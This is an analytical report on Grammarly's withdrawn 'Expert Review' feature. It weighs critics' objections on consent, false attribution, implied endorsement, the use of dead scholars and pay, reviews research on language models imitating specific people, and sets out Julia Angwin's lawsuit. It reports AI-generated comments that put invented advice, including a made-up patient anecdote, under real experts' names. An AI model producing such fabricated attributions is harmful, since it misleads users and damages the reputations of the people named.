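In the LinkedIn post that Futurism quoted, Vanessa Heggie objected to the lack of permission and the use of scholars' "names and reputation". Other critics said that a name beside a comment looks like an endorsement, that the advice misrepresented the people named, that using the recently dead was indecent, and that published writing does not contain what makes someone a good reviewer. Some of these complaints could be true without the others, since a company might get permission and still put bad advice under a scholar's name, or imitate a scholar well without having asked.

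### Consent

Superhuman has never claimed that it asked anyone for permission. It argued that it did not need to, starting from the true premise that nobody needs permission to mention a scholar. Academics name one another in footnotes, lectures and hostile reviews all the time. When The Verge asked whether the company had considered notifying the people it named, Alex Gay, a vice president, answered that they appeared because their works "are publicly available and widely cited", as Bonifield reported in *Grammarly’s sloppelganger saga* (2026). The company also said that the feature led users to influential scholarship, and it had a disclaimer denying any affiliation.

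Mehrotra made the fullest version of this case in his interview with Nilay Patel for The Verge. He argued that people who publish online hope others will use their work and credit them, which requires using their names. He thought Grammarly had behaved better than most AI products, many of which use people's work without naming them. If every reference to someone's work counted as a use of their name and likeness, he said, it would "break the internet". It would also stop Patel from doing his job, he said, since Patel had talked about him on his podcast the week before without asking him.

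Patel answered that his guests sign a release, but the release covers clips of them speaking. Mehrotra was right that Patel had not needed one to discuss him. So the lack of consent does not by itself show that Grammarly did anything wrong. The critics also have to say what it did that needed consent. Charging money cannot be the whole answer, because Patel's podcast makes money too.

Patel's listeners heard his own opinion of Mehrotra, whereas Grammarly's users got advice Patel had never given, with his name on it to make them take it more seriously. Rafid Mahmood, who studies large AI systems at the University of Ottawa, criticized this practice in Logothetis's *Online writing tool Grammarly facing lawsuit over AI expert review tool*, a set of comments from the university's professors. He said that a company raises serious concerns about consent and public trust when it uses a real person's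 identity without permission to make machine-generated content more credible.

The company could have used a shorter list of people who had agreed, as it did with the partner companies in Superhuman Go. A defender could add that asking was impractical because a language model produced the names while the user waited, but the company chose to build it that way. Bonifield mentions that after Wes Fenlon of PC Gamer found his name in Expert Review, a different AI company asked him for permission to do the same thing.

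The lack of permission was not hard to spot. Briefly's *A lot of journalism folks are offering editing advice* reproduces a journalist's account of running a draft about Expert Review through the tool itself. One of the resulting comments, under the name of the digital copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, was that the people named had not given permission.

The Present Age argued that Mehrotra turned every question about consent into one about quality, and concluded that the idea of needing permission to use someone's name "doesn't exist in his head". This overstates what the transcript shows, because Mehrotra did have a view about consent, which was that attribution does not require it. But the newsletter was right that his reasons for asking experts in future were about the product. He said the company wanted experts to choose to join because an agent would be poor without their help, and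 because their success would be good for the platform. Those reasons would disappear if the company found a way to make good agents without the experts.

### Attribution, inspiration and impersonation

If Expert Review was attribution, most of the other objections become weak. Attributing something to a person means reporting that they said or wrote it. This requires a real statement, a source the reader can find, and a faithful report of the source's contents.

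The smartwatch headline advice under Patel's name, credited to The Vergecast, meets none of these conditions. Patel said that he had been an editor for more than 15 years and had never said anything like it, on the podcast or elsewhere, so the comment could not be a faithful report of his words. It cited only the show, which has run for years, and gave readers no episode to check. Some other comments linked to archived copies of real Verge stories, but Bonifield found no editing advice in them.

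The note about *Bad Blood* is a little better because readers can check the book to see whether John Carreyrou introduces vivid details before dates and context. Reviewers routinely make such claims about a writer's work. But the advice to open with a chant echoing off glass towers is not in the book, and both the description and the advice appeared under Carreyrou's name.

Mehrotra also argued that the software generated each suggestion from someone's work and labelled it accordingly. On this account, the work only inspired the suggestion, which is a much weaker claim than attribution because the author may never have said it. Mehrotra compared the process to a podcast host reading someone's work on air and then giving a conclusion, which may be wrong. Patel replied that the conclusion would then belong to the host: "I'm not attributing that idea to them." Listeners could hardly mistake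 the host's conclusion for the author's, because the host is the one talking. In Expert Review, the expert's name appeared where a reviewer's name would normally go, and nobody else took responsibility for the comment.

Even a claim that someone's work inspired the advice is false if the work played no part in producing that advice. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it did. A general language model has probably learned something from Carreyrou's writing or from reviews of it, but it has also learned from many writing guides that recommend sensory detail.

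Impersonation would mean passing the software off as the person. Mehrotra agreed that this would be wrong but denied that it had happened, and his case is better than his critics allowed. A user who had read the notices would not have thought that Patel was writing the comments, though someone who saw only the comment in the margin might have. Patel's complaint, "You just made something up and put my name on it", describes false attribution, which can happen without anyone pretending to be Patel.

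Comparing Expert Review with ordinary teaching helps show where the fault lies. No one would object if a teacher wrote "Bourdieu would ask about class here" in the margin of a student's essay. Pierre Bourdieu, a French sociologist who wrote about how class shapes taste and education, died in 2002 and never saw the essay. The teacher is not quoting him and has not asked his heirs. But the remark is plainly the teacher's, and the student can ask what it means. The student can also check it by reading Bourdieu, since it rests on what he is best known for. If the remark is silly, the student will think less of the teacher, not of Bourdieu.

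Grammarly could have copied this approach. For example, its AI could have commented, under its own name, that David Abulafia paid close attention to the choices people made, and sent the user to a chapter of *The Great Sea*. That would have served the stated aim of helping users discover scholarship, arguably better than a made-up comment did, and Mehrotra's defence would largely have justified it.

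J.W. Brewer, a commenter on Language Log, thought that a company offering a similar service should be free to edit people's drafts by the rules in Strunk and White, the American style manual, and to say so, without paying the authors' heirs. Brewer called the rules bogus, but they are at least in the book. William Strunk was among the names in Expert Review, according to the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm. Proper attribution would have been easy in his case because he published instructions on how to write, while most of the others had published on other subjects.

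### Endorsement

John Kaag told Times Higher Education that putting scholars in the tool "implies endorsement or participation that was never agreed to". He thought Grammarly had used their authority as "a design choice" to make the feedback seem more credible and better suited to the field. Kaag has a stake in the question because he made his own chatbot under contract, but his claim does not depend on that.

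The company's answer was its disclaimer and the word "inspired". Brewer made the best argument for it, saying that "inspired by" conventionally signals that someone has not authorised a product and is not getting royalties. People in film and television know that "inspired by a true story" promises less than "based on a true story". He conceded that the public may not always understand this, and that Grammarly's explanations may have been faint enough to mislead. Another commenter, AntC, replied that Grammarly had gone beyond a general claim of inspiration by tying specific advice to particular people. AntC also wondered what the disclaimer's "informational purposes" could be if the company had made the advice up.

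The film comparison fails because viewers rarely care who authorised the story, while a writer who gets a comment on a draft cares a good deal about who it is from. The feature's name and its promise of insights "from" leading professionals suggested that experts had reviewed the draft, though none had. David Fewer, who teaches technology law at Ottawa, said in comments Logothetis collected that consumer protection depends on the general impression on users, whatever qualifiers the company adds. He was speaking as a Canadian lawyer, but the point makes sense outside the law too, because a notice at the edge of a panel does little if everything else in the panel suggests the opposite.

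Nobody has published a survey or an experiment on what users believed. Probably few thought Stephen King had read their coursework, but Kaag's objection doesn't depend on users believing that. A user could know that software wrote the comments and still assume that King had licensed his name, as celebrities do for perfume. That mistake is easy to make, and the disclaimer would have corrected it only for those who read it.

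### Misrepresentation

The company conceded this objection early. Mehrotra acknowledged it in his apology and later told Patel that the suggestion under Patel's name was poor. Newton wrote in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it* that the advice attributed to Kara Swisher was nothing like the blunt and funny suggestions she really gives. Julia Angwin's case was more serious. In a passage that The Present Age quoted, she called the invented anecdote about a patient "a deception that could end my career as a journalist".

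In the company's defence, most of the published comments are too bland to do much damage. Nobody will think worse of Carreyrou, for example, for favouring vivid openings. People also often misread each other in print, and Mehrotra reminded Patel that he did not always get the people on his show right either.

Scholars can reply when a critic misreads them in print, but they had no chance to correct Expert Review's comments, which appeared in other people's private drafts. The privacy limited the damage, since each comment had a tiny audience. But a historian could spend years arguing against a view without learning that students were getting it under her name.

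The objection about misrepresentation, unlike the one about consent, depends on how good the software is. If a later model gave exactly the advice Swisher would have given, it would no longer misrepresent her. She would still have reason to complain that nobody had asked her, and users would be more likely to assume she had taken part.

### The dead

Kathleen Alves, who teaches English at the City University of New York, called the feature "literally digital necromancy". Hisham Zerriffi, who works on forest resources at the University of British Columbia, called it "NecromancerLLM". Claire Aubin thought it was among the most cursed things she had seen in academia, and Winsome Marketing reports that Heggie called it "obscene". In a post that TechRound quotes, Krebs called the people on offer "colleagues", which explains some of the anger, since medievalists might have met Abulafia at a conference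 the year before.

One complaint behind the jokes about necromancy is that the dead cannot object. This is true, but it is also true of ordinary scholarship, where philosophy students regularly have to say how Aristotle would answer a modern argument. The dead also cannot lose work or income to an imitation. Zerriffi, for one, said the practice was wrong "dead or alive", so his objection did not depend on death.

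A dead scholar is worse off in one respect, because a living one who discovers a false attribution can publish a denial and readers will believe it. If the software had produced a comment under Abulafia's name urging a student to give more weight to deep structures, only a reader who knew of his disagreement with Fernand Braudel would have noticed the error. No such comment has been reported, but nothing in the feature would have prevented one.

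The other complaint is that it was disrespectful to include Abulafia, who had died only five weeks earlier. Nobody seems to have been shocked that the tool included John Dewey, who had been dead for 73 years. Philosophers disagree over whether the dead themselves can be wronged, but Abulafia's family, friends and former students certainly could be hurt. The company almost certainly did not pick him because he had died. If a model supplied the names, his may well have come from training text written while he was alive. Grammarly was still careless, because it appears that no person drew up the list of reviewers, and a person would have checked whether they were living.

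### Reputation and pay

In *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants* (2026), the television critic Ryan wrote that she had built her reputation since the early 1990s through reviews, investigations and a best-selling book. She objected to a company taking it for nothing when writers have fewer and fewer ways to make a living. Newton likewise complained that nobody had asked him, "much less compensated" him, while an annual subscription cost $144. In a statement that Defector printed, Angwin said that the company was selling "an imposter version of my hard-earned expertise".

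By The Present Age's count, Patel asked Mehrotra three times how much the company should pay him for using his name. Mehrotra never named a figure for that past use. He talked about attribution the first two times, and the third time about what experts could earn in future if they built agents for Superhuman's store.

The figure would probably have been small. Newton counted a dozen tools in the paid product. An equal split of the subscription, which overstates Expert Review's share, would give it $12 a year, to be divided among all the names the subscriber saw. Academics, unlike Ryan, are also used to reviewing without pay, as they usually do for journals.

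Yet journal reviewers know what they are agreeing to and can refuse. The Present Age made the same point about the websites that once asked writers to work for exposure. It was a bad deal, but the writers had to agree to it. The objection about pay is therefore weak if it means that Grammarly owes each scholar a large sum, but much stronger if it means that people should get to decide whether to sell the use of their reputation, and at what price.

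Mehrotra's own example supports the critics. He used to run product at YouTube and was proud of Content ID, which finds copies of a creator's video and lets the creator collect the money those copies earn. He said that the law did not require Content ID, and that Superhuman also wanted to do more than the law required. Patel could not imagine YouTube offering to have Marques Brownlee, a gadget reviewer, edit people's videos without paying him. Mehrotra replied that YouTube does not stop people from copying but helps creators find the copies afterwards. Expert Review still fell short of that standard, because the people named had no way to find their names and nothing to claim if they did.

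### What published text leaves out

Mayur Joshi, who studies information systems at Ottawa, thought the ethical problem was obvious and saw a deeper problem about knowledge. He told Logothetis that such systems mostly capture traces in text and miss the "situated judgment, problem framing, and standards of evaluation" that make someone an expert. His colleague Jasmin Manseau worried that treating scholars' work as data points for machines to reuse is a subtle form of dehumanization.

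Newton gave a good example of Joshi's point, though he was not writing about her argument. He edited his colleague Ella Markianos's report on the OpenAI protest himself before running it through Grammarly. He tightened the opening, but he also wondered whether they could use one protest to explore the wider backlash against AI, and what context that would need. They went back and forth for several rounds. The finished column is all that a reader or a model gets, and it shows none of this process.

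Mehrotra accepted most of this. He told The Verge that it is very hard to tell from someone's published writing how they would edit another person's work. He now wants experts to build agents by writing instructions for particular situations, watching what the software does with them, and correcting it, much as they would train a new employee. Patel doubted that even this would be enough. His producers have worked with him for years, and he still rewrites the scripts they draft in his voice.

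Winsome Marketing's blog found the basic idea of Expert Review sensible, since writers have always learned by studying masters, but blamed the company for not asking permission. A young reporter can indeed learn a lot about structure from *Bad Blood* without meeting Carreyrou. But a reviewer of a history paper has to judge whether the sources support the argument and which archive the author has overlooked. A historian's books show the results of such judgements about other material, and reviewing a new paper requires new judgements.

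The problem is that the comments offered users a particular person's expertise, not that AI feedback is bad. Newton regularly asks chatbots to edit his work and had found them much better than a year before. If Grammarly had left the names off, Joshi's objection would hardly apply, because nobody would have expected Abulafia's judgement from a writing assistant.

### The universities

Universities were in an awkward position, since many of them pay for Grammarly and some employ people who objected to it. Two weeks before Krebs's post, Daily Nous' *Grammarly Is a Cheating Machine* (2026) noted the company's boast that over 3,000 institutions trusted it, and asked why they did business with a firm whose product undermined their purpose. The philosophy blog expressed hope that the university staff who had supplied testimonials for Grammarly did not know what it had become. Its complaint was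 about cheating. It listed applying other authors' ideas to a paper among the things the software could do for a student, but did not mention that this involved scholars' names. One commenter, Sherri Lynn Conklin, had caught about 50 uses of AI in papers the previous semester, and Grammarly accounted for the largest share.

No university is known to have protested on behalf of its scholars. Times Higher Education asked Birmingham, where Heggie teaches, for comment and reported no reply. Birmingham's published guidance on using Grammarly did not cover Expert Review. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, called the feature "shockingly unethical" on Language Log. Penn's computing service, ISC, has offered Grammarly licences to Penn affiliates other than undergraduates for $87 a year since January 2026. Ottawa's press office circulated its professors' criticisms but took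 no position.

Institutions that turned against Grammarly did so for other reasons. Oberlin College ended its subscription because faculty felt that the newer tools did students' intellectual work for them, a spokeswoman told The Oberlin Review. A resolution on Grammarly by the LSU Faculty Senate (2026) noted that Louisiana State University had no policy on generative AI. By contrast, Chapman University's *Grammarly AI Agents Now Available to the Chapman Community* recommended the agents to students, faculty and staff as support for learning.

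There are innocent explanations for the universities' silence. Computing departments usually buy the licences, a scholar's name does not belong to the employer, and the company withdrew the feature within ten days of the first protest. But while the feature lasted, universities could have switched it off and kept the grammar checker. Boise State University's *Grammarly Education Feature Access* lists Expert Review as switched off, along with the AI Grader and the other agents, though the page gives no reason and the setting may have nothing to do with the protest.

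## Could the advice match what the named person would have said?

The advice could probably match what the named person would have said only by luck, at least where it concerned the particular faults of a draft. Nobody tested Expert Review systematically for this, so the evidence comes from a few journalists' trials and from experiments with other systems that imitate real people. In those experiments, language models were fairly good at sounding like someone, especially to readers who did not know the person, but much worse at predicting what the person would think about a specific question.

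### The trials by Newton and Angwin

Newton, who had already edited his colleague's draft, wrote that the tool's comments on it did not feel "like much of a review at all". He did not object to the sensory detail recommended under John Carreyrou's name, but he found the advice "anodyne" and wondered why anyone would need Carreyrou's name to give it. Kara Swisher often gives him suggestions, and he thought the advice under her name did not sound like her.

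Julia Angwin said the edits offered under her name were "making the sentences worse, more complex", according to Legal Reader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026). In her New York Times essay, which Language Log excerpted, she describes a sentence the tool proposed, which asked whether Meta could be "quietly leveraging this intimate information" to refine its advertising or serve its business interests "in unseen ways". Angwin thought it clunky and oddly unspecific. She was angrier about the anecdote with Laura, the invented patient, which she called "not only bad editing" but a deception, as quoted in the Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*.

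These trials covered only a handful of drafts. The testers chose which comments to publish, and terrible comments make a better story than sensible ones. The testers also had a grievance, and Angwin was suing over it. Nobody compared the comments blind, without knowing which came from the software. Newton never saw a comment under his own name, so he could only compare his edit with imitations of other people.

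Still, a single comment can show that the tool could make a bad mistake. Investigative reporters do not tell colleagues to make up a patient, and Angwin could tell from one comment that she would not have given that advice. The trials cannot show how often such comments came up, or whether some of the others were close to what the named person would have said.

### A model of Daniel Dennett

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on imitating a scholar, which predates Expert Review by more than two years. The researchers asked Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind who died in 2024, for permission and then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. Anna Strasser told Vice (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*) that a living philosopher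 had an advantage over Kant, because the researchers could ask him what he thought of the answers.

The researchers put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and then to the model. For each question, they kept four of the model's answers without picking the best ones. Participants tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, so guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time. The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to score 80 per cent, but the 25 who took part scored 51 per cent. The 302 participants who read a philosophy blog scored 48 per cent, and another 98 people with no special background scored close to chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

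The model often fooled the experts, but they did better than chance. They picked Dennett's answer from five options 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random guessing. The four machine answers shared the other 49 per cent, about 12 per cent each, so the experts chose Dennett's answer roughly four times as often as the average imitation. If they either recognised his answer or guessed at random, they recognised it about 39 per cent of the time.

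Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not regard their experiment as a Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine, because their participants could not ask questions. They also found that the model could imitate Dennett's style while misstating his views. A reader who knows only his style cannot catch such a mistake.

GPT-3 is very weak by today's standards, and a current model would write more fluent philosophy. But in other ways the experiment was easier than what Expert Review attempted. The researchers had trained the model on Dennett's collected works and asked it about subjects he had published on for decades. Grammarly probably gave a general model little more than an expert's name and asked it for that expert's opinion of a stranger's draft.

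### Strangers and acquaintances

Later researchers also found that people who know the person being imitated are harder to fool. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build several imitations of that person, all based on a small open model. They then asked people to rank the real reply to a question and five imitations by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer ranked some imitations first at least as often as the real replies. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for three years or more ranked the real replies first most often.

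The same researchers compared ways of building an imitation and found that fine-tuning worked better for everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter most, while retrieval helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. The best imitations combined the two. Expert Review probably used persona prompting without fine-tuning, possibly with some web search.

Most of Grammarly's users did not know the named experts personally. A student who has never had a comment from Swisher has little to compare a fake comment with, and may accept it because it sounds like something a journalist would say.

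Even friends can find it hard to identify each other in text. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had ten groups of three friends play a guessing game. In each round, one player questioned the other two in a chat, where one answered as themselves and the other pretended to be that friend. The questioners picked the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not reliably better than guessing.

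The researchers then built an AI impersonator of their lead author, with access to an archive of 434,085 messages, his answers to a personality test and a short autobiography. Questioners preferred it to a human friend's impersonation in 7 of 10 rounds, but picked the real man over it in 13 of 20. Both results could easily be due to chance. Wellyanto and colleagues also asked the friends in the first experiment how they had decided. They mostly mentioned word choice, typing habits and signs of personality, and seldom the person's values or preferences. They had little reason to discuss these, because the topics were ones like rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. An impersonator could therefore win the game without knowing what the person would say about anything important.

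### Imitating an author's style

Language models can now imitate an author's style very well if they are fine-tuned on that author's books. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had graduates of leading American writing programmes and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Readers were then shown a human imitation and an AI one, without being told which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style.

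At first, the models worked from instructions and a few examples. Readers with training in writing strongly preferred the human imitations (odds ratio 0.16, where 1 means no preference), choosing the AI passage a little under 30 per cent of the time. General readers with a college education had no clear preference on style. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. After that, the readers with writing training chose the AI passage about 74 per cent of the time, and the general readers about 80 per cent.

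The human passages were also imitations, so the experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can beat a trained writer at pastiche. Nobody compared the model's output with new writing by Atwood herself. But fine-tuning worked much better than prompting, and Expert Review probably used prompting. Cost need not have ruled out fine-tuning. The median cost of fine-tuning and generating the text was $81 per author, so 300 authors would come to about $24,000, plus the price of the books and the work of preparing them. In the related *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), fine-tuning took on average 583 times as many tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes) as prompting.

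Prompted models have more trouble imitating less literary writers. For *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), researchers gave models a few writing samples from each of more than 400 ordinary people and asked for new text in the same style. The models partly succeeded with news articles and emails, which follow shared conventions, but struggled with blogs and forum posts.

### Predicting a person's answers

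A model can learn an author's style relatively easily because a single book contains thousands of examples of their sentence length, favourite words and punctuation. But the author's opinion on a particular question may appear once or never, and the model then has to infer it from other information about the person. Researchers have tested how well models do this by using digital twins, which are language models given information about a real person so that they can answer questions in that person's place.

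In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues ran 19 studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They gave each person's answers to a model to create a digital twin, then asked the people and their twins new questions, such as whether they would share a certain article on social media.

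On a scale where 1 means the twin gave exactly the same answer as the person, the twins scored 0.748 on average. Random answers scored 0.629, and the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734. A model given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and political party, did practically as well as the full twin, at 0.746. The twins also reflected differences between people poorly. When Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins who did the same, the average correlation was only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested models on personality questionnaires, likewise warns that a low average error does not prove that a twin reflects the individual.

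Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed four datasets, including the one from Peng's team. They split each person's answer into the average human answer to the question and that person's difference from the average. Much of the models' accuracy came from predicting the average.

Some of the difference between people is noise, since nobody answers a long survey exactly the same way twice. To measure this noise, the researchers used a survey in which people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61 per cent of the variation in how people differed from the average was stable. Most of this stable variation came from people's reactions to particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. The model captured about a tenth of these stable reactions, while the person's own earlier answers captured 58 per cent.

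More information about the person helped only a little. In the data from Peng's team, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. In the same data, fine-tuning on many people's answers made the models' answers nearly or fully as varied as human ones, but it made the models worse at predicting which person would give which answer. Stronger models released since then may do better.

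Editing advice can be divided in a similar way to survey answers, though the tasks differ. Almost any editor would tell a writer to tighten a slow opening, which is like the average survey answer. People would pay for Swisher's advice because she would notice things that other editors would miss. The comments that Newton and Angwin published look much more like the average, which would explain why they were so bland.

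Ahn and colleagues found that the models captured about a quarter of people's particular reactions to questions about their support for policies, but less than 1 per cent on the other questions in the same survey. The personas may have contained more information relevant to policy, though the researchers could not rule out that the model simply made better use of the relevant information it had. If the first explanation is right, an imitation of David Abulafia would be most reliable on subjects close to his published arguments. It might correctly object that an essay on medieval trade left out the merchants' own choices, but it would be much less reliable on whether the essay's second section should come first.

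### Does an expert's name improve the advice?

Telling a model to act as an expert does not reliably make its answers more accurate, although the technique is popular and AI companies have recommended it. This weakens a reply Grammarly could have made, that users wanted good advice and did not much care whether Carreyrou would have given it. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on difficult multiple-choice questions in science, engineering and law, asking each question 25 times under each prompt. Prompts such as "You are a world-class expert in physics" did not reliably improve accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. One model did somewhat better with expert prompts on one of the two tests. Another often refused to answer when the question fell outside its supposed field.

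Hu, Rostami and Thomason found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) that the effect of an expert persona depends on the task. On a test of factual knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 per cent with a short one and 66.3 per cent with a long one. On open-ended tasks, which another language model graded, expert personas raised scores for writing but lowered them slightly for the humanities. In one example, the persona turned a short request for feedback into a fuller email with a subject line and a list of specific questions. The researchers thought a persona mainly strengthens what a model has learned about tone, format and following instructions, and interferes with recalling facts.

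Both teams used general descriptions of experts, and a real person's name might work differently. A famous name could call up more specific associations, such as *Bad Blood* and its vivid scenes. But if the effect is similar, a historian's name in the prompt could make a comment sound more professional without making it more likely to be right about the history.

Expert Review's comments may also have been similar from one name to another. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 60 papers from a machine-learning conference. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity score of 0.811, compared with 0.882 for AI reviews. The gap was wider for reviews of different papers, at 0.470 for humans and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. So the AI reviewers tended to make similar comments whatever the paper. Nobody has published a comparison of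 Expert Review's comments on one draft under several names, which would have been easy to make while the feature was running.

### From writing to editing

A model that could imitate Carreyrou's prose perfectly might still be unable to edit as he does, as Mehrotra more or less conceded. An editor may tell one writer to add a scene and another to cut one, and a writer who likes to open with vivid detail may well tell a beginner to put the news first. To learn such habits, a model would need drafts paired with Carreyrou's comments on them. His books contain neither, and their style may partly reflect his own editors' work.

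For most scholars, evidence of how they comment on drafts exists but is private. Journals usually keep referees' reports confidential, and a supervisor's notes on a thesis chapter stay with the student. The nearest thing in print is the book review, which shows what a historian like Abulafia looks for in other people's work. But he writes reviews to help people decide whether to read a finished book, not to help the author revise it. Helen Sword, whose name also appeared in the tool, is an exception because she has published guides to academic writing.

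Researchers have still tried to use publications to imitate a scholar's reviewing. *The Relic Condition* (2026) describes bots built from the published work of two scholars. Each bot commented on a real early-stage doctoral proposal, and both reviewed the same manuscript. Three senior academics rated the reviews for qualities such as proportion, consistency and practical use, and the comments on the proposal for accurate diagnosis and sensible priorities. These ratings are a good test of whether a bot gives useful advice, but they don't measure whether the scholar would have given the same advice. One of the imitated scholars did inspect the material that the researchers had distilled from the publications, but that inspection didn't test the bot's reviews.

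*MirrorMind* (2025) describes a much larger test, covering 200 scientists with 30 to 60 publications each. The researchers wrote 16 questions per scientist. Half were about whether the scientist had worked on a certain concept, and a model could often answer those from a list of titles. The other half were about how the scientist thinks, which is closer to testing judgement but still quite different from commenting on a student's draft.

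### A blind test for Expert Review

Superhuman could have tested the feature before launch. It could have paid twenty of the named experts to take part and found ten unpublished drafts in each expert's field that neither the expert nor the model had seen. The expert would write three short comments on each draft. The tool would then comment on the same draft under the expert's name, under the name of someone else in the field, and under no name. A colleague who knew the expert well would also write comments imitating the expert. Someone else would then remove the names and credited works from all the comments and make them similar in length.

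The judges should be people the expert has edited, such as former students or reporters. They would see the five sets of comments in random order and pick the expert's. A judge who guessed would be right 20 per cent of the time, as in the Dennett experiment. The company could also ask ordinary users to judge, to find out how easily they mistake the imitation for the expert.

A second comparison would show whether the name made any difference. The software would produce one set of comments under Swisher's name and another under Carreyrou's. Without being told about the names, judges would read Swisher's real comments and choose the set that came closer. If they chose the set under her name only half the time, the name would have lent the advice authority without making it reflect her judgement. With 200 drafts and independent judgements, pure guessing would usually give a result between 43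 and 57 per cent, so a moderate advantage would show up. In a test of only 20 rounds, like the one between the AI impersonator and the real man, one side has to win at least 15 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Editors are not perfectly consistent, so each expert should also comment on some of the drafts again a month later. An imitation can't be expected to match an expert's first comments more closely than her own second set does. The experts could also mark which unlabelled comments they would be willing to sign. That is an easier standard to meet, since Swisher might agree with a sensible suggestion she would never have made.

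Abulafia was still alive when the feature launched, so the company could have asked him to take part. Former students of experts who had already died, such as Carl Sagan, may have kept drafts with the experts' comments on them. With permission from the students and the experts' families, researchers could have run the tool on those drafts and compared its advice with the comments.

Nobody can run the full test now that the feature is gone, but Mehrotra said the company had logged all the interactions. If those logs are disclosed in Angwin's lawsuit, and the users' drafts can be kept private, she could read a shuffled set of comments with the names removed and try to pick out the ones attributed to her.

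## Was it lawful to use living people's names without asking?

No court has yet decided whether Expert Review broke the law. Julia Angwin's claim under New York law looks strong, because the state forbids companies from using a living person's name for trade without written consent, and Superhuman never asked for hers. Her claims under California law could bring in more money, but a judge may decide that law does not apply to a New Yorker. She may also find it hard to show whose names users saw.

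### The right of publicity and copyright

The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, image or voice. In the United States it is mostly state law, and the rules differ by state. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait had appeared without her consent on about 25,000 advertising posters for flour. The decision was so unpopular that the legislature passed a statute the following year, which is now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law. California passed its own statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, in 1971. Its courts also recognise a right of publicity under common law, which judges develop through their decisions.

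Copyright protects the wording of an article or book, but not a name, a fact or a general way of writing. It often belongs to someone other than the author. The Wall Street Journal, where Angwin worked from 2000 to 2013, probably owns the copyright in what she wrote there, but not her name.

If a company prints "Recommended by Julia Angwin" on a notebook without asking her, it is using her name to sell a product. Copyright doesn't help her, because the company has copied nothing she wrote. If a website reprints one of her old investigations in full, under her byline, the main complaint is about copying, and the newspaper that published the investigation may be the one entitled to complain.

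Expert Review was closer to the notebook. Its comments were short and newly generated, so a copyright claim over them would be weak unless a comment repeated a passage from someone's work. The companies that trained the underlying language models may have copied a great deal of writing, but Angwin has not sued over that copying.

Federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, state-law claims that are really copyright claims under another name. Companies often raise this defence when someone sues over a photograph or a performance, and Superhuman could try it too.

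### Angwin's four claims

Angwin makes four claims in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), two under California law, one under New York law and one for unjust enrichment. Some news reports mentioned only New York law, and others added a claim of false endorsement that she did not bring.

For the California common-law claim, Angwin has to show that Superhuman used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that this injured her. The narrower claim under section 3344 applies to a company that "knowingly" uses someone's name on or in products, or to advertise or sell them, without prior consent. Courts also look for a direct connection between the use of the name and the commercial purpose. Angwin alleges that Superhuman used the names to sell access to Expert Review and linked products.

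The New York claim also has four elements, but different ones. The company must have used the person's name, in New York, for advertising or trade, and without written consent. Section 50 makes this a misdemeanour, and section 51 lets the person sue. Angwin does not have to prove that anyone was deceived, and she has to prove that Superhuman acted knowingly only to get the extra damages that a jury can award.

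Angwin's fallback claim is unjust enrichment. She argues that Superhuman made money at the experts' expense and that it would be unfair to let the company keep it.

Angwin says Superhuman invaded the experts' privacy, took away their control over the commercial use of their names, linked them to work whose quality they could not check, and paid them nothing. The complaint also gives the example of a user who follows advice under Angwin's name, gets a bad grade or a poor evaluation at work, and blames her for it. She does not say that this has happened to anyone, but she may not need to, since lost control and lost payment are the usual injuries in such cases. *Classmates.com, the right of publicity, and copyright preemption*, by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2021), discusses a California ruling on old school yearbooks in which the judge was willing to infer economic injury from the use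 of non-celebrities' names in advertising. That would help the more obscure scholars whose names appeared in Expert Review.

### The proposed class

Angwin is suing for herself and for "all persons in the United States" whose names Superhuman used in Expert Review without their consent. She also proposes a subclass of those who lived in New York State. For the judge to approve either group, she must show that it has too many people to join the suit one by one, that her claims are typical of theirs, and that the questions they share matter more than those that differ from person to person. Her lawyers say a class action makes sense because each person's damages may be too small to pay for a separate suit.

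The class leaves out people abroad. In Malte Kirchner's test for heise online, Expert Review brought up the names of several German journalists, and those who live in Germany would get nothing from a settlement or verdict in this case. They could still sue on their own, in Germany or possibly in the United States, but they would need a lawyer willing to take a claim that may be worth very little. Section 50 protects only "any living person", so the use of dead people's names raises separate problems.

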